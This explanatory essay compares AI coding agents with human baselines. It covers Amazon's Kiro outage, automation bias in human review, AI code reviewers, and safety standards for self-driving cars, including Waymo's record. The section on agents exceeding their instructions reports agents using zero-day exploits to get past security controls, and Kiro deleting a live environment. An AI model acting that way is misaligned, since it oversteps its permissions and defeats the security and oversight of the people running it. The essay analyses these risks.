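In mid-December 2025, a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve its actions. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, and one of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

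Amazon blames the outage on user error. It says an engineer's access was misconfigured and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it acknowledges that they were involved. The permissions made the deletion possible, and if the press account is right, it happened because Kiro decided to delete the environment. An engineer with the same access could have done that too, so judging whether the agent made the outage more likely requires knowing how often engineers with that access delete environments.

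The outage was also less severe than its length suggests. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier, in October, that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon attributed that outage to a bug in its automation software. The two outages lasted almost equally long, but the October one affected far more people.

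The March 2026 dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting it was prepared for.

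Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). This rule would hold AI-assisted work to a stricter standard, whatever its measured failure rate.

Amazon denies most of this. It says the meeting was routine, that it didn't introduce the approval rule, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims. By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site, which suggests that Amazon tightened its controls in some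 way, even if not through the reported rule.

The deleted phrase doesn't settle the matter, because a manager might remove it for being embarrassing or for being wrong. A separate problem is that most datasets would record the wiki incident as a human error, since the engineer made the change and no AI had written any of the code. Yet the engineer might not have made the change without the tool's advice. A company that counts only changes written by agents would miss failures like this.

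Neither side has published the most useful figures: how many of Amazon's changes involved AI, and how often those changes failed compared with the rest. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of engineers to use Kiro every week. At that level of use, AI would be involved in many incidents even if it made none of them more likely. So Amazon could be right to call AI's involvement a "coincidence", but a handful of outages isn't enough evidence to show that.

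### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Kiro stayed within its permissions, according to the press account of the December outage, but some agents in 2026 exceeded theirs. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that OpenAI staff described at the Black Hat security conference. Agents had used zero-day exploits, which attack vulnerabilities that defenders don't yet know about, to get past security controls that kept them from their goals.

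Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, argues that this was hardly a mistake in the usual sense, because the agents pursued their tasks in ways that people would not have chosen. He writes that others would call it unreasonable if a colleague broke through the company's security to finish a task. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more like a person's.

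He worries most about agents that respond to outages. An agent that can't repair a complicated failure might keep trying instead of calling for help, and each attempt could make things worse. The engineers who eventually step in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since, possibly while it was still making changes. In the harm formula, this would mean a longer repair time for the failures that were already the worst.

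People exceed their instructions too. Engineers share passwords, switch off alarms that annoy them and occasionally sabotage an employer, and a human baseline that leaves this out makes people look better than they are. Hochstein compares the agents with a reasonable colleague, but it would be fairer to compare an agent's worst behaviour with people's worst. Without a count of the tasks that agents completed normally, we also can't tell from a few incidents whether agents overreach more often than people do.

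Even so, it does seem to be a different kind of error in two ways that affect the comparison. First, the usual measures don't detect it. If an agent breaks into a system to get the data it needs and then delivers a working change, the change counts as a success in the change failure rate. Second, the harm can spread beyond the part of the system the agent was working on. A bug in the shop's payment code mostly harms people who are paying, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle can damage systems that nobody connected with the task, including other companies' systems.

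A small risk of this kind could outweigh the cost of the shop's ordinary failures. Suppose that in one change out of 100,000, the agent acts outside its instructions and does $10 million of damage. That adds an expected $100 to the cost of every change, the same as ordinary failures that occur in 5% of changes and cost $2,000 each. At 3,000 changes a month, the shop would have about a 70% chance of seeing no such case in its first year.

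## Can human review make up for an agent's errors?

An engineer who checks an agent's changes before they go live will stop some of the faults from reaching customers. The share of changes that are still faulty afterwards depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewer fails to notice:

residual error rate = agent's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers miss

A better agent can let more faults reach customers if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, so 4% of changes reach customers with a fault. The company then switches to an agent that gets only 6% of its changes wrong, but the reviewers get used to good work, read less closely and catch only 20% of the faults. Now 4.8% of changes reach customers with a fault. To keep that rate from rising above 4%, the reviewers would have to catch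 at least a third of the new agent's faults.

As an agent improves, reviewers could catch a smaller share of its errors even if they read as closely as before. The agent has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, and the ones it still makes are harder to spot. There is also a good deal of evidence that people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Complacency is a related problem in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails, as can happen to drivers who supervise partly automated cars.

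Researchers distinguish two kinds of resulting errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, the shop's agent might not mention double charges in its pull request, and the engineer might never think of them. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The engineer would make this error if the pull request said that a repeated payment can't charge anyone twice and the engineer believed it, although the code shows otherwise.

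In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes the founding experiment, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right.

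The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it stayed silent on (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Too much trust in the aid therefore doesn't seem to explain their overreliance, and a warning that an agent makes mistakes may not do much to keep its reviewers alert.

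Students who used the aid still did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them with the events it got right. An automated system can make people much worse at catching its errors and still improve the overall result, as long as those errors are rare and no more harmful than the ones it prevents.

Professional pilots made errors of commission too. In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Afterwards, the same pilots said that this warning alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire, and that leaving the engine running would be safer unless they saw other signs.

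Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two made errors of commission and errors of omission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. That makes sense, because people can learn to check each instruction, but with an error of omission there is no instruction to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. An engineer who reviews an agent's changes between other jobs works in much the same conditions.

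Some people follow wrong instructions because they skip the check, some check but discount what they find, and some look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. A log showing that the reviewer opened every changed file would therefore be weak evidence that the review worked.

### Does experience help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied specialist reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. With each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

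| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that these figures may not carry over to hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so part of the gap between their results with right and wrong suggestions may show how much good advice helped rather than how much bad advice hurt.

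A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included the missing comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but they suggest that experience protects people from being misled by some AI errors. This is a reason for the shop to have senior engineers review the agent's riskier changes.

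### How people review code written by AI

Code reviewers say they are stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored pull requests than human ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. However, reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say, since the pilots who shut down their engines also described a stricter rule than the one they had followed.

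An experiment on actual decisions found no sign of this extra strictness. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject one proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and was labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what reviewers did, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

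Reviewers didn't approve a revision just because it came from a machine, which is mildly good news for people who worry about automation bias. But complacency would be expected to develop over months of work with an agent that is nearly always right, and a label in an experiment can't reproduce those conditions. The effect of complexity is also a concern if agents send reviewers long, intricate changes, as Claude Code often did in Kraishan's data.

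Perry and colleagues found overconfidence in people who wrote code with an AI assistant, not in reviewers. But the person who asks an agent for a change is often the only one who checks it, and someone who is overconfident in the code has a reason to stop checking. An engineer who asked for the receipt page and saw it work might not think to try requesting the password file through it.

Records of real reviews are harder to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers may have been more careful with the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more correction.

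A long discussion doesn't prove a high catch rate either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises older research on human-written code, which found that most defects reviewers catch make the code harder to understand or change, rather than making it do the wrong thing. A reviewer could leave ten useful comments on the payment service and still miss the double charge. None of these studies measured the share of an agent's faults that reviewers catch in their ordinary work, which the shop would need to calculate its residual error rate.

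### Changes that nobody reviews

Human review can't catch errors in changes that no person reads. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset had no recorded review by people or AI. Another 22.7% were reviewed only by AI agents, which leaves 15.9% with a recorded review involving a person. The share that people actually reviewed is probably higher, because someone can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

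Agents' work looks less supervised than people's in these figures mostly because of where the agents were used. Within projects that had both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have a review of some kind.

The comments people wrote in those reviews did differ. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Without these commands and routine messages to automated tools, reviewed pull requests averaged about 0.6 human comments if an agent wrote them and 1.1 if a person did. Many of the remaining comments were short approvals, so the averages don't measure how carefully people read the code, but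 they suggest that people discussed the agents' code less.

The formula can include changes that nobody reviews:

residual error rate = agent's error rate × (1 − share of changes reviewed × share of errors caught in review)

Suppose the shop's reviewers have 250 hours a month, enough to spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 changes. With 3,000 changes, they must either cut each review to 5 minutes or review a third of the changes and skip the rest. If the agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and a proper review catches 60% of the faulty ones, reviewing a random third leaves 8% of changes faulty, twice the 4% that would remain if they properly reviewed every change. If they review the riskiest third instead, and it contains two thirds of the faulty changes, 6% remain faulty.

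Some companies seem to be running short of review time. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6% and the median time in review by 441.5% between low and high AI adoption. Longer reviews aren't necessarily closer ones, because a pull request can spend most of that time waiting. In the same comparison, pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, according to Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026). This is a relative increase, so we can't tell from it what share of changes went unreviewed. Ardan Labs cautions that the data are observational and that companies adopting AI faster may differ in other ways, such as delivery pressure.

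### Can a person and an agent do better together?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes a good case that testing agents on their own makes them look more dangerous than they are. He objects to a laboratory safety test whose developers judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. He argues that a laboratory with an AI assistant overlooks a hazard only if the researcher and the assistant both miss it. People miss things because they are tired or focused on something else, while a model doesn't get tired, so the two should often miss different hazards. He cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

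In Radpour's example, the person identifies 80% of hazards and the AI 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% × 30% = 6%, far fewer than the 20% that the person would miss alone. Independence here means that the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard that the person misses than one the person catches. If the person misses a share a, the AI misses a share b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

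share that both miss = ab + r × √(a(1−a) × b(1−b))

The calculation also assumes that the person stays as alert with the AI as without it. The next table shows what happens when either assumption fails.

| The person, with the AI's help | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Still catches 80% | 6% | 11.5% |
| Catches only 50% | 15% | 21.9% |

If only one assumption fails, the pair still does better than the person alone, so Radpour's argument holds even with a fair amount of complacency. If both fail, the pair misses more hazards than the person would alone. Radpour himself calls uncritical deference to a wrong AI the most dangerous case.

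The second assumption failed in Skitka's experiment. The aid missed 6 of the 100 events. If the students who used it had been as watchful as those without it, they would have missed about 0.2 of those six on average, but they missed 2.4. In software, an agent and its reviewer are also likely to miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to see. The shop's agent overlooked the slow bank partly because neither the request nor the tests mentioned it, and a reviewer with the same information could easily overlook it too.

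The order of the work also matters. Radpour has in mind an AI that checks a person who is already looking for hazards. A coding agent usually writes the change first, and the engineer then reads a finished solution, often with a confident explanation, instead of attempting the problem independently. Radpour's argument therefore better supports having an agent review engineers' changes than having engineers review an agent's.

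Radpour cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments, but it gives his view mixed support. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone at tasks where people beat the AI, and worse than the AI alone at tasks where the AI beat people. If agents become better than their reviewers, overruling them could start to do more harm than good.

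### AI reviewers

A company that can't review every change itself can have another AI do it, and many already do. By Faros' count, an AI agent reviews 25% of pull requests. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it is cheap enough to check everything. But it adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that having two models from the same family review code, with only the code to work from, is close to having one model review it twice. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, but close to 30% if they nearly always missed the same ones.

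*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the test material, 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer, because the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude, which suggests that using a different model isn't enough if that model is a weak reviewer.

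Models can also overrate each other's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that it is rarely clear from public records which model wrote or reviewed a change, so we can't yet tell whether this happens in code review on GitHub.

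Newer AI reviewers still miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the project and run their own tests. They accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. The reviews cost about 9 cents each with the largest model and half a cent with the smallest.

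Shen and colleagues count 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests as wrong. If a reviewer accepts 45% of those, about 7.5% of all the changes that pass the tests are wrong and get through review. This may overstate the reviewers' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. A careful human reviewer might have accepted some of those too.

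An AI reviewer may also make the human reviewer less careful. An engineer who sees that an AI has already approved a change has one more reason to skim it, just as the second person in Skitka's crews didn't add a full second check. The shop therefore can't estimate the share of faults that get past both reviewers by multiplying the AI's miss rate by its engineers' miss rate from before they had an AI reviewer. It would have to measure the miss rate of the two working together.

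### Whose error rate should the bar apply to?

The human baseline for software usually includes a colleague's review, so the fair comparison is between an agent with the review it will actually get and engineers with the review they actually get. If a company lets its agent deploy code without a human reviewer, the agent and its automated checks have to meet the standard on their own.

The shop's own figures show how much can depend on the reviewers. In the first comparison, 12% of the engineers' drafts were faulty and 4% of their deployed changes failed, so the checks in between removed about two thirds of the faults. For the agent, the figures were 15% and 3.6%, a reduction of about three quarters. The agent met the parity standard only because reviewers were stricter with it. If they had removed only two thirds of its faults, 5% of its changes would have failed, and it would have missed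 the standard. The shop should also count the time spent on extra review as a drawback of using the agent.

For this reason, the agent's error rate before review is still worth knowing. Suppose one agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, while another gets 5% wrong and reviewers catch 20%. In both cases, 4% of changes are still faulty after review. But in a week when the reviewers are too busy, the first agent's rate rises to 10% and the second's to only 5%. If the shop can't guarantee review, it should choose the second agent.

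Review also comes too late for some errors. The agents Hochstein describes broke through security controls while working on their tasks, before there was finished code to review. The shop would have to limit such behaviour through the agent's permissions and judge it by the agent's own record, not the combined record of the agent and its reviewer.

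## What standard are self-driving cars held to, and how have they measured up?

Regulators have had to set a standard for self-driving cars, whose mistakes can kill people. Most compare the car with a human driver, but few accept the average driver as the standard.

### The careful driver and the average driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport minister to write safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars.

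A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words, calling for safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", according to *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport's (2026) consultation on the UK's principles. An older UN rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, Regulation 157, instead defines what isn't allowed. Under that rule, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025).

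For self-driving cars, "careful" matters as much as "competent", because a competent driver may still text at the wheel. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarises the new standard as matching a competent driver, which leaves out care. The Department for Transport points out that average drivers include people who can drive well but don't always do so, as well as people who are drunk or distracted.

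The death rate for careful drivers could be well below the average for all drivers. Suppose, hypothetically, that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, while drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover the other 10% and have 5.5. The average is then 1.09, the actual American rate in 2013. A self-driving car with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would have a death rate 17% below the average but 50% above that of careful drivers.

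Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister, compared total harm instead of individual drivers. It considered self-driving systems justifiable only if they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. In that case, unavoidable remaining risks were no reason to keep the cars off the road. It added that introducing such systems might even be ethically required if they could prevent harm.

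German law is inconsistent. Nolte and colleagues found that one part of the regulation on permits accepts the general risk typical of local traffic, while another asks for tests showing that the car is safer than human-driven ones. A third part says the authorities must withdraw a permit if they can't rule out danger to life, and they couldn't rule that out for any car on a public road.

| Rule | What the car must match or beat | A car exactly as safe as the average driver |
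|---|---|---|
| UK Act, first aim | Careful and competent drivers | Fails |
| UN Regulation 157 and the new draft | A competent and careful driver | Fails |
| German ethics commission | Total harm from human driving | Fails, because harm doesn't fall |
| German permit rules, one passage | The usual risk of local traffic | Passes |

"As good as a human driver" can mean parity or a stricter standard, depending on which driver is used for comparison. Similarly, in the first comparison, the shop's agent passed when measured against all the engineers but failed against the senior ones.

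The UK's Act allows a standard higher than "careful and competent", and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted one. The Department for Transport instead proposes that self-driving cars match a careful and competent driver. It argues that nobody has defined what a better driver would do, and that adding to the UN's requirements would delay cars that could already be preventing crashes.

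### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The UN's vehicle forum approved the new regulation in June, but it isn't in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect about a month later, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. More than a fifth of the agreement's parties would have to object to stop it, which means at least 13 of the 62. That total comes from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026), which also reports that the countries that voted were unanimous. The regulation will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

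The United States voted for the same rules under a separate agreement that gives each country more discretion. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country starts its own process for adopting the text and can still decline in writing.

The UK is further behind. Its consultation on safety principles was due to close on 9 September, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect. In its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the whole scheme to be running in the second half of 2027.

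None of these rules gives a maximum crash rate. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the record of the forum's discussions, the new UN regulation relies less on tests with a pass mark than on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring after release and a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough). A proposed amendment to the guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, without presuming any one method is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different human baselines.

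The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically useful figures, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision counts also come too late, because the minister has to decide before the cars are in wide use.

The draft principles describe behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. An examiner can check for these before a car goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That is a demanding baseline, but a car could drive well in front of an examiner and still have a rare, lethal fault. The Department for Transport expects careful behaviour to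 lead to fewer crashes, which is plausible but must be checked on the road.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND why road tests can't settle the matter in advance. Suppose a car has the average American driver's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car with no deaths is at least as safe as the average driver, its developer must drive far enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

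n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if no one died in that time. A single death would mean that the fleet had to drive further.

Estimating the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

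Testing the rates of more common events takes far less driving. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than that. Safer cars have to be driven farther before their safety can be measured, because they crash less often.

Fleets have since grown much larger. CTV News cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis (driverless taxis) in China and the United States in 2025. If they all drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in about two months. Real robotaxis spend time parked and charging, and they belong to companies with different software, so evidence about any one system builds up more slowly. Still, large fleets can provide the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to gather with test cars, but only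 after the regulator has let them onto the road.

The formula also assumes that the death rate stays constant. But companies often update their cars' software, so miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. Anyone measuring a coding agent has the same problem whenever its maker changes the model.

### The case for admitting cars that are only slightly better

If the evidence comes only after release, someone has to decide how safe self-driving cars must be before they are released. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 scenarios of how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

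In the long run, waiting to introduce self-driving cars did not reduce deaths in any of the conditions the study explored. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the finding that, in the short term, introducing them early saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

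One reason for this is that slightly safer cars start saving lives at once. The other, which can matter much more, is that cars improve faster once they are on the road because they gather experience.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars do a fifth of the driving as soon as the law allows them. At 10% safer than average they save 20 lives a year, and at 75% safer they save 150. If they can improve from 10% to 75% in five years on the road, but would need ten years with testing alone, then early release saves 850 lives over those ten years and waiting saves none. If testing alone also took five years, early release would save only 100 more lives than waiting. Most of the case for early release therefore depends on how much faster the cars improve on the road than in testing.

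The example also assumes that people keep using the cars. Suppose that a few shocking deaths in the fifth year lead the government to ban them for ten years. By the end of year 15, the early policy has saved only 100 lives, while the policy of waiting, which admitted better cars after year ten, has saved 750. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving worried about a related risk, and held that automated driving is justifiable only if attacks on the cars' computers, or weaknesses in the systems, won't lastingly destroy confidence in road transport.

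It is hard to say how likely such a backlash is. Surveys suggest that people want these cars to be safer than human drivers, and research cited by the Department for Transport found that a standard above "careful and competent" could raise public support considerably. But Cruise's history suggests that a company can lose the public's trust without ruining the whole industry.

Another objection is that the cars may not replace average drivers. In the invented split between careful and careless drivers, a car 10% safer than average has 0.98 deaths per 100 million miles. It would save many lives if its customers would otherwise have driven drunk, but cause more deaths if it replaced sober taxi drivers with a rate of 0.6. RAND's early policy and the UK's first aim therefore conflict, because a car only 10% safer than average would almost certainly be less safe than a careful driver.

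Nobody could verify a 10% improvement in advance, because measuring the death rate to within 10% also takes about 35 billion miles of driving, according to the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier RAND study. A regulator who followed the early policy would be admitting cars that it only believed to be 10% safer, and some of them would turn out to be worse than human drivers.

Finally, total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose 900 of the country's 1,000 deaths are people in cars and 100 are cyclists. If self-driving cars change those numbers to 700 and 200, total deaths fall by 10% but cyclists' deaths double. The UK's draft principles would count against such a car because they oppose any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues more generally for adding legal, regulatory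 and ethical criteria to the overall balance of harm. Nolte and colleagues partly agree, but reply that established definitions of risk can already include more than physical harm.

If early self-driving cars are safer than the drivers they replace, and the public tolerates their mistakes, then delaying them does lead to more deaths, as RAND found. These objections only cast doubt on whether those two conditions hold.

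### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, has the most detailed record of any robotaxi company. In 2025, its researchers Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. The Department for Transport cites the study's findings that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction was 82% each for cyclist and motorcyclist injuries. Waymo has since published figures for more miles.

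Kusano and colleagues estimated the human crash rate for this comparison from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. They counted only crashes involving passenger vehicles, and only those on surface streets because the driverless service didn't use motorways at the time. They divided these crashes by an estimate of the miles people drove there. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a driver has more chances to hit someone in a mile of central San Francisco than in a mile of quiet suburb.

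Researchers comparing self-driving cars with human drivers also had to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers but estimate the true number at 103. A self-driving car with 90 injuries per 100 million miles would therefore be worse than human drivers by the reported figure but better by the estimated one.

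Robotaxi companies can't leave out their minor crashes as easily as human drivers can. Under the rule described in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves a vehicle that has to be towed. The company must also report many lesser crashes every month, including those in which its car hit something and caused any property damage. Few people report a scraped bumper, so a comparison of all crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparisons of serious crashes are fairer, because people rarely manage to hide those.

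A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers' insurance records would predict. The bodily injury figure is based on two claims, compared with an expected 26. The two methods are very different but gave similar results, which makes it less likely that either result depends on a quirk in its baseline. However, both used data that Waymo supplied.

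The first criticism outsiders make is that Waymo's employees wrote the crash study and the company supplied the mileage. Anyone can check the study's crashes against the reports to NHTSA, but those reports don't include the miles driven.

A second criticism is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The UK's draft principles would require a comparison with drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. If Waymo's cars have 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average driver, a careful driver would have to be nearly seven times as safe as the average one to match them. That seems unlikely, though it might be possible in a city with a lot of drunk driving.

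In 2022 Waymo used simulations to compare its system with a stricter standard than real drivers, a model of an alert, unimpaired human. It reconstructed fatal crashes in part of Arizona and replaced one of the drivers with either the model or its own system. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%, a much narrower gap than the one between Waymo's system and real drivers. Waymo built both the simulation and the model, so this is weaker evidence than its record on the road.

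The most serious gap in the evidence concerns deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that robotaxis haven't driven far enough for anyone to know whether they kill fewer people. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have about 0.6 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles, and more than half the time they would have none. Robotaxis could therefore cover that distance without a death and still be no safer than people in this respect. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a system could in principle prevent the common crashes and still cause deaths through a rare fault that people don't have.

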